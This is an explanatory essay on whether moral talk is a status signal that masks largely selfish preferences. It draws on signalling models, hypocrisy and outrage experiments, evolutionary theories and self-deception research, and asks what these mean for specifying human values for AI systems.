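# Is moral talk a signal that hides selfish values, and does it matter for specifying what people value?

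## What does the claim say, and why does it matter for value specification?

The signalling hypothesis is that moral talk serves mainly to improve the speaker's standing with other people, and that it misstates largely selfish preferences. Moral talk covers what people say about right, wrong, duty and virtue, including their praise and blame of others and the ideals they claim for themselves. A signal is an act that changes what others believe about a trait they cannot observe directly, such as loyalty or generosity. The hypothesis matters for value specification, which means stating what a person or group wants precisely enough for an AI system to pursue it. The obvious first step is to ask people what they value, and the hypothesis is a reason to distrust their answers.

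### The exchange between Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy

In 2021 Wei Dai published a short essay called "Morality is Scary". Dai is a computer engineer who writes about the philosophical side of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Dai thought that many alignment researchers assume people know, or at least suspect, that they are confused about morality and are willing to reason their way to their real values. He believed this was true of moral philosophers, the researchers themselves and few others. He quoted a long passage by the journalist Will Storr to describe how morality works in most people.

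Storr argues in *The Status Game* (paperback 2022) that people everywhere compete for status through games of dominance, success and virtue. A New Statesman review (2021) describes these as winning by brute force, by talent and achievement, and by asserting one's ideological purity and goodness. According to Ethical Systems' *The Status Game Doesn’t Have to Be Zero-Sum*, the virtue game rewards people who are conspicuously moralistic, obedient and dutiful, with religious and royal institutions as examples.

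In the passage Dai chose, Storr writes that "we use our displays of morality to manufacture status," and he thinks it is good that we do. In his view, status is the reward that gets people to put others, mostly fellow players in their status game, ahead of themselves. He cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, only thirty-one of which were anonymous. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many donors gave to relatives, who would have known their identity anyway. On Storr's account, genes supply only a few vague instructions, such as to appear virtuous and to favour one's own group, and the local status game determines the rest. So the Malagasy of Madagascar have a taboo against eating a blind hen, and Marie Stopes, the birth control campaigner whom the Royal Mail put on a stamp in 2008, could advocate eugenics in her own day.

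Dai concluded that if this is where most people's values come from, an AI that faithfully serves those values may still produce a terrible future. Part of him feared many such futures more than one in which a misaligned AI wipes out biological life.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied that nearly everyone's morality is something like a status game, including that of philosophers, whose tribe awards status for different things. Dai agreed, but the two disagreed about whether the game shapes people's actual values. Dai reasoned that if he arrives at his values by reflection and most people arrive at theirs by playing for status, the two sets of values will probably end up far apart. Kosoy wrote that people's values are "to a large extent genetic and immutable", and that reflection and status games determine only which values people pretend to have,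 "for game-theory reasons". On her view, two people in different strategic positions may profess opposite moralities while wanting much the same things.

However, she says in the same thread that most people's true values give some weight to others' happiness, roughly what we call empathy, though the weight is "very unequally distributed". She later adds that people mostly care little about what happens "far" from them, in some sense other than physical distance, and may pretend to care more. When Dai objected that such a small weight has not stopped people from committing atrocities in the name of morality, she agreed.

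Kosoy and Dai also differ in how sure they are of their own values. Kosoy is moderately sure what hers are, and more sure that they are close enough to other people's to allow a reasonable compromise (she proposes, as a minimum, a private utopia for each person). Dai says he does not know what his values are or should be. He wants the world to keep its options open for whatever he might conclude later, and he worries that people whose morality is a status game would use AI to get rid of their doubts.

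Dai then told Kosoy that her theory was new to him and asked why she believed it. She replied that she had thought of writing it up but did not feel motivated enough, and that for now she could offer some links and "vague gesturing" towards the economist Robin Hanson's signalling theories, the psychologist Julian Jaynes's theory of consciousness, and "belief in belief". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took that last phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and uses it for thinking that you believe something when your expectations show otherwise. The thread moved on to how an AI might bargain between people with conflicting wishes, and Kosoy did not give her argument for fixed values there.

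Dai's side does not have much more evidence. In a separate discussion, a reader complained that "status" seemed able to explain anything, and that its defenders count both talk about status and silence about it as evidence. Dai conceded that the idea is not very scientific or well studied, but said that without it he finds it hard to explain why moralities vary widely between communities, why people drop their values for no philosophical reason, and why whole communities drift into extremes. Another reader offered more ordinary explanations. On this view, children absorb the beliefs of the culture around them and mostly hold them sincerely, and groups can radicalise because moderates leave, which makes the remaining average more extreme and drives out the next most moderate members.

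### What it means to state a preference exactly

The claim that moral talk is false assumes that people have actual values that it misrepresents. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls terms like "human values" notoriously imprecise, and says the prominent remedy is to define values through preferences, using the tools of rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. The paper finds that this approach dominates alignment in theory and practice, although its proponents admit that it has serious technical and philosophical difficulties.

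A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what their choices imply they want, given assumptions about their beliefs and rationality. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

Take a woman, Anna, who tells her friends that everyone ought to give to charity and gives very little herself. Suppose her utility function has the simple form

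U = S + w × O

where S measures how well things go for Anna, O measures how well they go for strangers, and w is the weight she puts on strangers. A gift would cost Anna 100 units of her own good and bring strangers 1,000. She gains by giving only if w × 1,000 is more than 100, that is, if w is above 0.1. Her talk suggests a w somewhere near 1. Her closed purse suggests a w of 0.1 or less. In these terms the signalling hypothesis is the claim that people profess higher weights than they have, and Kosoy's version is that the true weights are small for most targets without being zero. (A fuller formula would give each other person a separate weight, high for Anna's daughter and low for someone she will never have anything to do with.)

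An observer cannot infer w from Anna's behaviour without knowing both what she believes and how reliably she acts on it. If she believes that the charity wastes most of its income, so that strangers would receive only 50 units, she will keep her money even if w is 1. She may also intend to give but never get round to it.

A preference is selfish if its object is the person's own good, as when Anna wants comfort or admiration for herself. A preference that strangers be fed does not become selfish because Anna acquired it in a way that served her. The hypothesis is about how large S is relative to w × O in what she wants, not about how she came to want it.

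Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* describes the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems are properly aligned with an appropriate set of values. The signalling claim matters here because a system could misjudge people's values by relying on either what they say or what they do. A system that believed what Anna says would send strangers money she would rather keep, while one that relied on her conduct might mistake her low opinion of a charity for indifference to the poor. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) warns that fitting AI systems to observed human behaviour can introduce its own statistical biases. The paper opens with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who set a machine going and cannot effectively interfere with it had better be sure that its purpose is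 the one they really desire. If the signalling hypothesis is right, people's moral talk may not reveal what they really desire.

### Four versions of the hypothesis

People who say that morality is "just signalling" can mean quite different things by it, and Anna's case fits at least four.

She may be lying. She knows she doesn't care what happens to strangers, and she praises charity so that her friends will think better of her. This is preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that one does not hold in private. She could correct what she says about her wants if she had a reason to be candid.

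Or Anna may deceive herself. She sincerely believes that she cares about the poor, but whatever drives her choices gives them almost no weight. Robin Hanson is the writer most associated with this idea. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)*, Tyler Cowen credits Hanson's book *The Elephant in the Brain* with a theory in which signalling explains a great deal of human behaviour. Self-deception makes Anna's report as false as lying would, but it is harder to catch, because she would pass a lie detector test. In the 2021 thread, Kosoy suggested using perfect lie detectors to keep people honest when they tell a future AI what they want, then wondered whether anything could detect self-deception.

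A third possibility is that Anna inherited a disposition to praise generosity because ancestors who praised it won allies and mates and so left more descendants. She doesn't know this, and none of her plans depend on it. Here the hypothesis is about the function of moral talk. It leaves open what Anna wants, because natural selection could have produced the praise by making her care about others or by making her talk persuasively about generosity without caring about them at all.

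Finally, years of approval may have really changed what Anna wants, which Dai calls preference alteration. In a model he set out separately from the 2021 essay, communities reward members who show more virtue than average and punish those who show less, and people respond partly by altering their preferences and partly by falsifying them. Pretending is mentally taxing, since one has to keep track of two sets of preferences, but people who sincerely want to help strangers give up money and time to do it. If Anna's preferences have changed in this way, she is saying something true about herself when she praises charity.

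In Dai's model, a person's moral concerns work like departments with budgets. Anna may give so little because social reward has given her concern for distant strangers only a small budget, and she may talk as if it were large. Her praise would then reflect a real preference but overstate its strength.

Dai reserves the term "preference alteration" for changes in what a person wants for its own sake. Such changes are easy to confuse with ordinary calculation. Someone who follows a television series only to have something to discuss with colleagues, and who would drop it as soon as they did, has acquired a new habit to satisfy an old want. Legal scholars face a similar problem. *Does the Law Change Preferences?* (2021) contrasts writers who hold that law changes what people want and value with others who hold that it changes only the perceived drawbacks of doing what it prohibits.

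Lying and self-deception make moral talk a false report of preferences. Preference alteration makes it true, if perhaps exaggerated, and an evolved function is compatible with either. Much of the argument over whether morality is "really" selfish confuses these four cases. It treats evidence that moral talk earns status, which we would expect in all four, as evidence that speakers don't mean it. Storr's thesis doesn't require speakers to be insincere. The passage Dai quoted describes people who feel good about moral acts that only an imaginary audience sees. It also includes the writer Arthur Koestler's account of joining the Communist Party in 1931, when "the whole universe falls into pattern", and he sounds sincere.

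Older moralists were already divided along these lines. La Rochefoucauld, whose *Maxims* appeared in 1665, thought our virtues are mostly vices in disguise. He described a self-love that people often fail to notice in themselves, which is close to self-deception. Bernard Mandeville, in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), explained virtue mainly by social reward. He argued that lawgivers could not pay people for denying themselves, so they praised them instead, and moral virtue was "the political offspring which flattery begot upon pride". In his account, praise redirects a selfish passion but leaves it selfish. Friedrich Nietzsche, in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), traced the esteem for humility and pity to the resentment the weak felt towards the strong. His claim is about the hidden origins of these values, so someone who has never heard of it could hold them with complete sincerity.

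Kosoy's position requires lying or self-deception to be the usual case, and preference alteration to be rare or shallow, since largely immutable values cannot change much to win approval. Her word "pretend" suggests lying, while the theories she points to suggest that people mostly fool themselves as well. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, dispute the premise that values are largely immutable. They cite extensive evidence that preferences are layered, change over time and take shape through interaction, and they object to alignment work that treats them as fixed targets. Kosoy could answer that this evidence concerns surface preferences, the means people adopt, and that the underlying wants stay the same. Moral variety between cultures does not settle the question either, because changed values and changed pretences would look much the same from outside.

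If Dai is right, there may be no older, more authentic wants beneath the moral talk for a machine to recover, and it would find only what the local game has made of people. If Kosoy is right, those wants exist, but people are unreliable sources on them. We then need to know whether the hypothesis is true in a form that makes moral talk a false report of what people want and, if it is, whether anything precise would be left to specify.

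## If moral talk is a signal, is it insincere?

Signals are often true. A gazelle that leaps straight up in front of a predator signals that it would be hard to catch, and it usually would be. So people who win trust by talking about morality may still be describing accurately what they want. Whether a signal is accurate depends largely on how difficult or harmful it would be for someone without the signaled trait to send it.

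### Signals that cost something

The economist Michael Spence set out the argument in 1973, using job applicants as his example. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, but they can see how much schooling he has. Spence assumed, for the sake of argument, that schooling teaches nothing useful and that productive people find it easier. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and anyone else is worth 1. A unit of schooling costs a productive worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. Employers offer 2 to applicants with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to the rest. A productive worker pays 0.75 to earn 1 more, so he gets the schooling. A less productive worker would have to pay 1.5 for the same raise, so he doesn't. Employers therefore guess correctly who is productive and have no reason to change the offer.

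Caring can work in the same way. Suppose being trusted brings anyone a benefit of 10, and regular helping, such as a weekly shift at a shelter, is a burden of 4 for a caring person and 12 for a selfish one. The caring person gains 6 by helping. The selfish person would lose 2, so he doesn't help, and people are right to trust only those who do. But if the selfish person finds an easier way to help, perhaps by turning up only when others will notice, and his burden falls to 8, he gains 2 and helps too. Observers then can't tell the two apart by seeing them help.

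Helping is a smaller net loss for someone who cares about the people helped. In the formula used earlier for Anna, U = S + w × O, w is the weight she puts on strangers' good. Suppose a shift takes 12 units of her own good and gives strangers 80. If her w is 0.1, the strangers' gain is worth 8 to her, so her net loss is only 4. Someone with a w of zero loses the full 12. If everyone had a w of zero, everyone would lose the same 12 by helping, and helping could not show who cares. An honest signal of caring therefore requires that some people care.

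But helpers may not care much about strangers. With these figures, helping is worthwhile for anyone whose w is above 0.025, because the trust makes up for 10 of the 12 units and concern for strangers has to make up for only the other 2. Anna could work at the shelter every week, send an honest signal and still value a stranger's good at a thirtieth of her own. This argument is consistent with Kosoy's view that most people give others a small weight, but it rules out the view that nobody gives others any weight, at least if helpers really are more caring than other people.

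Observers seem to judge character by how much a person sacrifices. Johnson and Park (2021), in *Moral signaling through donations of money and time*, cite experiments in which people judged donors more by what they gave up than by how much good the gift did. In their own studies, people thought better of those who gave time than of those who gave a comparable amount of money, although they correctly believed that the money usually does more good. Someone who wants admiration thus has a reason to choose the more visible sacrifice over the more useful gift, even if she also wants strangers to do well.

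### Words that cost nothing

Most moral talk takes much less effort than a shift at a shelter. Saying "I care about the poor" takes almost no effort for either a caring person or a selfish one. If listeners believed it, both would gain 10 by saying it, so both would say it and listeners would have no reason to believe either.

Economists call statements of this kind, which anyone can make without penalty and no one can check, cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such talk can carry some information if the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. Suppose that people's levels of caring run evenly from 0 to 1, that the listener wants to judge Anna's level correctly, and that Anna wants him to put it 0.1 too high. She wants to look good, but not so good that her friends ask for more than she is willing to give. Each of them loses in proportion to the square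 of the distance between his actual judgment and the one they want. Anna can't credibly state her exact level, because the listener would expect her to exaggerate and discount what she said, and she would then exaggerate more to compensate. The best they can manage is two vague messages, "not very much" if her level is below 0.3 and "quite a lot" if it is above. If she wanted him to overrate her by 0.25 or more, he would learn nothing from her words. Someone who wants to be trusted however little she cares is in an even worse position, because her interests and the listener's don't overlap at all.

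Punishing lies can make a claim to care informative again. Suppose that friends expose half of the selfish people who claim to care, and that anyone accused of lying loses friendships and favours worth 24. A selfish person who makes the claim then faces an expected loss of 12, which is more than the 10 he hopes to gain, so he keeps quiet. If the friends also wrongly accuse one caring person in six, a caring person faces an expected loss of 4 and still speaks up. These losses are the same size as those in the original example, but nobody has to work a shift at the shelter.

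People do appear to impose such a penalty. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) ran five studies of how people judge characters who condemn wrongdoing. In one, 619 participants responded to four scenarios, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Participants took condemnation as a sign that the speaker behaved well, and they found it more convincing than a direct statement of good behaviour. In *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, Westra suggests this is probably because people who assert their own virtue look immodest, so they have to convey it indirectly.

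The participants judged people harshly when their condemnation of a behaviour falsely implied that they avoided it. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* reports that the participants thought less of a character who downloaded music illegally and condemned the practice than of one who did it and denied it. They rated "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behaviour while admitting that they sometimes do it, no worse than people who do it and say nothing. Admitting an unrelated fault didn't bring the same leniency. The participants seem to have objected mainly to the false information about the speaker, since the honest hypocrites broke their own rules just as much.

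These are opinions about invented characters, and the penalty may not be universal. Westra and Kelly (2024) note in *Natural Born Jerks?* that the tendency to judge hypocrites more harshly than silent wrongdoers does not appear in more interdependent, non-Western cultures. The penalty also depends on someone seeing the conduct. Anna's friends can find out whether she visits her mother, but they will rarely catch her neglecting people on another continent. If penalties keep moral talk honest, we should expect people to exaggerate most about distant people and causes, which is roughly where Kosoy thinks they pretend.

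### Punishing wrongdoers

People sometimes make real sacrifices to condemn wrongdoing, as when a bystander confronts someone who has cheated a third person. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, asked why anyone would do so. Their model has two kinds of people, those who do best by cooperating when others trust them and those who do best by taking the money. People choose partners without knowing which kind they are facing. The same arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile, such as repeated dealings or rewards from leaders, also make it worthwhile to deter selfishness in others, so trustworthy people should lose less on balance by punishing. But helping someone directly should be better evidence of trustworthiness, so punishing should become less common, and less informative, when people can also help.

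They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with about 400 pairs of players in each of three conditions. One member of each pair, the Signaller, first played a game with other people. Depending on the condition, the Signaller could share money, pay to punish a player who had refused to share, or do both. The other member, the Chooser, then decided how much money to send the Signaller and could take the Signaller's earlier behaviour into account. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the Signaller decided how much to give back.

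| | Only punishing possible | Only helping possible | Both possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who punished | 41% | – | 30% |
| Signallers who helped | – | 81% | 82% |
| Extra share Choosers sent to punishers | 16 points | – | 4 points |
| Extra share punishers returned | 8 points | – | no reliable difference |
| Extra share Choosers sent to helpers | – | 39 points | 37 points |
| Extra share helpers returned | – | 25 points | 22 points |

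The results fit the model closely. When Signallers could only punish, Choosers trusted punishers more, and punishers did return more. When Signallers could also help, fewer of them punished, and punishing no longer predicted how much they would return. Helping was common and predicted returns whenever it was an option. Jordan and colleagues add that punishers need not be trying to signal anything and may be motivated only by moral outrage.

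This is good evidence that some moral behaviour is both rewarded by others and honest, but weaker evidence that the people behaving this way care about others. In the model, a trustworthy person is someone who gains by cooperating, and that could include a perfectly selfish person who expects to deal with the same people again. The experiment also measured people's existing inclinations to punish, help and return money without varying what each of these cost them, so it doesn't directly test whether punishing costs trustworthy people less.

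Later studies also found punishment to be a weaker signal than help. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game*, players spent more on punishing and helping when someone was observing them, but the increase was larger for helping, and observers preferred helpers as partners more strongly than they preferred punishers. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid third parties to punish, and the people they punished then contributed less to others. They argue that when punishers profit, punishment is no longer a clear signal of their motives. Spence's reasoning would predict this, because payment removes the cost that separated one kind of punisher from another.

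Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, whose work Kim and Zuckerman Sivan describe, argue that audiences think people who enforce moral rules are more sincere than others, although enforcers are more likely to have broken the rule in private. Wei Dai suggests how this could happen. Suppose a community can, with some effort, investigate anyone's private life (he mentions Red Guards searching homes for books and diaries), and it investigates those it suspects. Someone with something to hide then has an extra reason to denounce others loudly. If that reason is strong enough, the guilty gain more from denouncing others than the innocent do, and denunciation becomes evidence of guilt. Whether condemnation is an honest signal therefore depends on the setting, so we cannot assume that the result from a game with small stakes holds in a political purge.

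### Outrage when no one is watching

If people expressed outrage only to impress others, concern for their reputation should not affect their outrage when nobody could identify them. In an example from *Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2019), you miss an office collection for the homeless because you are in a meeting. Later, a stranger in the street insults a homeless man. Nobody from work is there to see your reaction, but Jordan and Rand expected you to be angrier than if you had been able to give.

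Jordan and Rand tested the idea in seven anonymous experiments in which 8,440 people rated their outrage at a player who kept 30 cents instead of splitting it with someone else. About half of them also had the chance to share their own money with a different person. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 35.2 among those who could not share and 30.2 among those who could. The chance to express outrage did not reduce sharing in the one experiment that tested this, where 66 per cent shared when sharing was their only task and 67 per cent when they could also express outrage. The difference in outrage persisted when Jordan and Rand left out participants who wrongly believed that other players could affect their pay.

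The 5-point gap is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and Jordan and Rand concede that the people who could not share may have rated themselves angrier without feeling any angrier. Either way, no one who knew them could have rewarded them for it, so deliberate deception is an unlikely explanation. The result suggests a habit of reacting as though reputation were at stake. Of the four versions of the signalling hypothesis set out earlier, it best fits the one about function, in which Anna's outrage is real but its strength depends partly on how much it would help her reputation. It may also fit self-deception, which has its own evolutionary explanation.

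### Moral grandstanding and its defenders

The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke use the term moral grandstanding for moral talk meant to gain status. In their view, public moral talk exists to improve people's moral beliefs or the world, and grandstanding corrupts it. People who compete to look good make ever stronger claims, exaggerate their outrage and join in public shaming. Onlookers become cynical, polarised or tired, and stop taking part.

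Tosi and Warmke allow that grandstanders may sincerely believe every word they say. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2019), their joint study with the psychologist Joshua Grubbs, makes this explicit by defining grandstanding by its motive. If two people post the same sentence about injustice, one mainly to persuade and the other mainly to impress, only the second is grandstanding. The study used six samples, from 356 undergraduates to 2,519 adults matched to the US population, and followed one sample for a week and another for a month. Participants reported their own motives for moral talk, including seeking admiration (prestige) and seeking to shame or subdue opponents (dominance). People who reported stronger motives of this kind also had more status-seeking personalities and more moral and political conflict in their daily lives.

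Some people admit that they want status from moral talk, and they differ in how much they want it. But the study does not establish how much moral talk is grandstanding, because it relies on people to report their own motives, and those who deceive themselves about wanting status would presumably deny it.

In *Is Virtue Signalling a Perversion of Morality?*, the philosopher Neil Levy says Tosi and Warmke offer no evidence that the main function of moral talk is improvement, and suggests that signalling may be one of its central functions. He compares moral talk to religious practices such as fasting and tithing, which are hard to fake and so help believers identify people they can safely do business with. This may be part of why Quaker merchants trusted one another in the early industrial revolution. Levy thinks secular moral claims now partly serve the same purpose. A commenter replied that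 Tosi and Warmke are saying what moral talk ought to achieve, so a claim about the role it actually plays cannot refute them. That seems right, though it doesn't affect Levy's separate claim that signallers need not be hypocrites.

Levy compares hypocrites to hoverflies, which look like wasps but cannot sting. The disguise works only because there are enough real wasps for birds to take the warning seriously. He infers that most virtue signallers are probably honest, but the analogy supports only the weaker claim that enough of them are honest for the signal to be worth trusting. If you gain 20 from a trustworthy partner and lose 5 to a fake, you benefit on average from trusting everyone who sends the signal as long as more than one in five is trustworthy, so most signallers could be fakes. The honest share has to be much higher when misplaced trust does a lot of harm.

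Westra accepts Tosi and Warmke's view of what moral talk is for and defends virtue signalling as a means to it. Many harmful practices persist because people think that others follow them and expect them to do the same. British gentlemen kept duelling long after they had accepted the arguments against it. The night before a duel killed him, one of them wrote in his will that he was bowing to the "unwarrantable customs of this wicked world". Duelling ended when it came to look vulgar, partly because a popular press ridiculed it. On Westra's account, people who condemn something in public tell their peers what the group now expects, whatever their motives. Moral talk is therefore useful evidence about norms, but it can be poor evidence about preferences, since a whole community can uphold a rule that none of its members privately likes.

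Moral talk may also become true later. Westra and Kelly imagine Alice, who announces online that she is going vegan, partly because she finds the arguments persuasive and partly because her friends have started to look down on her. She enjoys the approval but lapses in private until a friend catches her with a meat pizza. The embarrassment helps her stick to the diet, and eventually the thought of meat disgusts her. At first she misrepresents how she lives and perhaps how much she wants to change. A year later the same words might describe her accurately, partly because of the wish for approval that made the announcement suspect. This is preference alteration in Dai's sense, and it means we can't tell what Alice wanted from a record of what she said unless we also know when she said it.

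### Incentives and the trouble with "status"

Not everything people do for social reward is a signal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection when Dai described his own model of moral change as virtue signalling. When Christiano obeys the law, he is partly showing that he is law-abiding, but to a large extent he is just responding to incentives that exist because other people want him to obey it. Economists would describe public virtue as signalling only to the extent that it benefits people who are virtuous in private more than it benefits others. Dai agreed that his model didn't really match the economic concept, and said he had used the phrase because it was established.

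Signalling differs from conforming to avoid a penalty. If everyone already knew everything about you, you would have nothing left to signal, but you could still be fined. Suppose Anna's colleagues frown on anyone who skips the office collection, so they all put in five pounds, and so does she. Her colleagues learn nothing about her from the gift, and nobody is deceived. The gift is also nearly useless as evidence of her w, because she would have given the same amount if w were zero. People can conform to a moral norm without being insincere, but an AI system that took their conformity as evidence of what they value would be recording the norm instead of their values.

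Christiano's distinction also helps answer the complaint that "status" can explain any behaviour. A signalling model is easier to refute than a vague appeal to status, because whoever proposes it has to specify what each person gives up to send the signal. Jordan and colleagues predicted that the chance to help would make people punish less, and that the chance to punish would not make them help less. Either prediction could have turned out to be wrong.

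The idea that people react to reputation even when nobody is watching is harder to test, because both public and private behaviour count in its favour. Jordan and Rand partly address this by predicting that, if the reaction is a mental shortcut, people who deliberate less should show it more. This was true in anonymous experiments on costly punishment but, as predicted, not in experiments where reputation was at stake. Deliberation also made no such difference in the outrage experiments, where condemning cost nothing and Jordan and Rand had made no prediction. All these tests involve small sums and brief encounters between strangers, so they leave open Dai's broader claim that status explains why whole communities adopt the moralities they do.

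## Does a selfish evolutionary origin make moral motives selfish?

Many people who suspect that moral talk hides selfish values appeal to evolution. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist,' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Natural selection spreads traits that help their carriers, or their carriers' relatives, leave descendants, so moral feelings presumably spread because they benefited the people who had them. This can make the feelings seem selfish underneath.

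### Why a trait spread and what moves a person now

Biologists distinguish the ultimate cause of a trait, the reason it spread, from its proximate cause, whatever produces the behaviour in a living animal. Ernst Mayr made the distinction famous in 1961 by asking why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. The proximate cause was the bird's response to shorter days and a cold front. The ultimate cause was that warblers eat insects and those that stayed for the winter starved, but the bird didn't need to know this to migrate.

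Men who got up at night for a crying baby had more surviving children than men who slept through it, which helps explain why fathers are commonly disposed to get up. But a father gets up because he loves the baby. He would do the same for an adopted baby, even though that wouldn't spread his genes.

The usual argument from evolution to hidden selfishness confuses an ultimate cause with a proximate one. People praise generosity, the argument goes, because praising it helped their ancestors, so the function of the praise is to benefit the speaker, so the speaker is trying to benefit herself. The confusion is in the last step. It is easy to miss because a biologist may use "interests" to mean a person's reproductive success, while the reader takes it to mean what that person wants. Kosoy's remark that people pretend to have certain values "for game-theory reasons" is ambiguous in the same way.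 The reasons could be Anna's own, or they could explain why a tendency to moralise spread among her ancestors, who may have been entirely sincere.

None of this shows that moral motives are sincere. Evolution is likely to have given us whichever motives worked best, and evolutionary theorists disagree about which those were.

### What the rival accounts imply about sincerity

Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping someone unrelated can spread if the help is likely to be returned. In his example, a drowning man has an even chance of dying unless someone jumps in, and the rescuer runs a one in twenty risk of drowning with him. If the two later change places and the favour is returned, each has cut his risk of death from one-half to about one-tenth. Trivers called models like his "designed to take the altruism out of altruism", which sounds like Ghiselin, but he argued that selection would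 produce real sympathy, gratitude and guilt. He also argued that people should distrust anyone who helps without generous feelings, because such a person is less likely to help next time. He expected some people to fake these feelings and give back slightly less than they receive, so his theory predicts a mixture of sincere and faked emotion, but it doesn't specify the proportions.

Richard Alexander, in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), added that helping can benefit the helper through reputation. For example, Anna helps Ben, who never repays her, but Carol hears about it and decides that Anna would make a good friend. Alexander described conscience as a voice that tells us how far we can serve our own interests without running intolerable risks. By "interests" he ultimately meant reproductive interests, not Anna's desires. The reputation argument explains why a tendency to help spread,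 but it leaves open whether Anna's conscience works by estimating risks or by making her unwilling to let Ben down.

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber (2013) think that people competed to be chosen as partners in shared work. Someone who kept too much of the proceeds lost her partners to fairer people, and someone who gave away too much did worse than she needed to, so selection favoured a sense of fairness. They argue that the most efficient way to get a reputation for being moral may be to be moral. Suppose Anna could gain 1 unit by cheating a partner whose future cooperation is worth 100 to her. Cheating benefits her on average only if the chance of discovery is below 1 per cent. If she often mistakes a 3 per cent risk for a negligible one, she will do worse than someone who never considers cheating. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity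 Costs* similarly argues that working out a separate rule for each new situation may be so demanding that selection favours agents who consistently pursue one goal, which may take account of others. Of the accounts described here, partner choice gives the strongest reason to expect sincerity, but the reason is weaker for people Anna will never deal with, since they can't drop her as a partner.

Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban (2013) propose instead that moral judgment evolved to help bystanders choose sides in other people's disputes. If bystanders all back the stronger party, the strong can do as they like. If they back their own friends and relatives, the two sides may be evenly matched and the fight may be long. If they all oppose whoever broke a known rule, they end up on the same side and the fight is short. For this to work, bystanders have to judge what each person did, regardless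 of who did it, which would explain why people condemn some acts that harm nobody. Anna can sincerely believe that her own cousin is in the wrong, but even sincere condemnation is poor evidence of w, the weight she puts on strangers' good, because she could find theft outrageous and care nothing for the victim.

### Deceiving ourselves in order to deceive others

The theory that gives the signalling hypothesis its best evolutionary support also comes from Trivers, who set it out at length with William von Hippel in 2011. Liars may look nervous, they have to keep track of both the truth and their story, and people punish them more severely than those who make honest mistakes. Someone who believes her own falsehood avoids these problems. She can come to believe it without elaborate planning, for example by looking for flattering evidence and stopping when she finds some.

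Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson apply the idea to institutions in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They compare what people do with what they would do if their professed motives were driving them, and infer a hidden motive from the difference. In one study they discuss, people would pay about as much to save 2,000 migrating birds as to save 200,000. Donors who mainly wanted to save birds would presumably pay more to save a hundred times as many. Simler and Hanson think much charity is a way of showing off wealth and kindness. But people might also give the same amount because they respond to a mental picture of a single bird covered in oil. In that case their concern for birds would be badly aimed but not selfish. When people's behaviour doesn't match their professed motives, those motives can't fully explain it, but we need other evidence to identify what is missing.

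One objection to the theory is that people are bad at spotting lies. In a 2006 review of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If liars rarely get caught, they have little need to fool themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these experiments mostly involve strangers telling unimportant lies, with no chance to ask questions, while our ancestors lied to people who knew them well.

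False beliefs can also harm the person who holds them. If Anna wrongly believes she is generous, she may promise more than she will want to give. Self-deception therefore benefits her only when she gains more from persuading others than she loses by acting on the false belief. This is most likely for beliefs she rarely has to act on, which may include her belief that she cares about people on another continent.

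Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory in 2019 with 688 participants who took a difficult test. Half learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. These participants became more overconfident in their private estimates of their own performance. When the experimenters raised some people's confidence by giving them randomly distorted feedback, those people became more persuasive. This is good evidence that a chance to persuade others changes what people believe about themselves, but the stakes were small and the beliefs were about ability, so it doesn't show that people deceive themselves about how much they care.

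A further objection is that "self-deception" may be just ordinary bias. For one part of the mind to lie to another, it would have to know the truth and hide it at the same time. The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks this usually doesn't happen, and that people are just less critical of evidence they like. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, disagree. They cite a 1984 experiment in which George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to keep a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. Some participants were then told that a bad heart increases tolerance of cold, and others that it reduces it. When they repeated the test, most of them shifted their tolerance in the direction that suggested a healthy heart. Being less critical of the evidence would not explain this, because the participants were producing the evidence themselves.

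In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's model, one part of the mind acts, and another part, which cannot observe the motives directly, infers them from the actions. A person chooses whatever gives the greatest sum of ordinary satisfaction and the pleasure of good news about herself. Suppose Anna thinks her concern for the poor could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. A gift costs her 10, and she would pay 30 to be able to think of herself as a 1 instead of a 0. If people like her always give, she learns nothing from giving and still thinks of herself as a 0.5. Refusing would convince her that she is a 0, a loss of 15. Since that is more than the gift costs, she gives even if she really is a 0.

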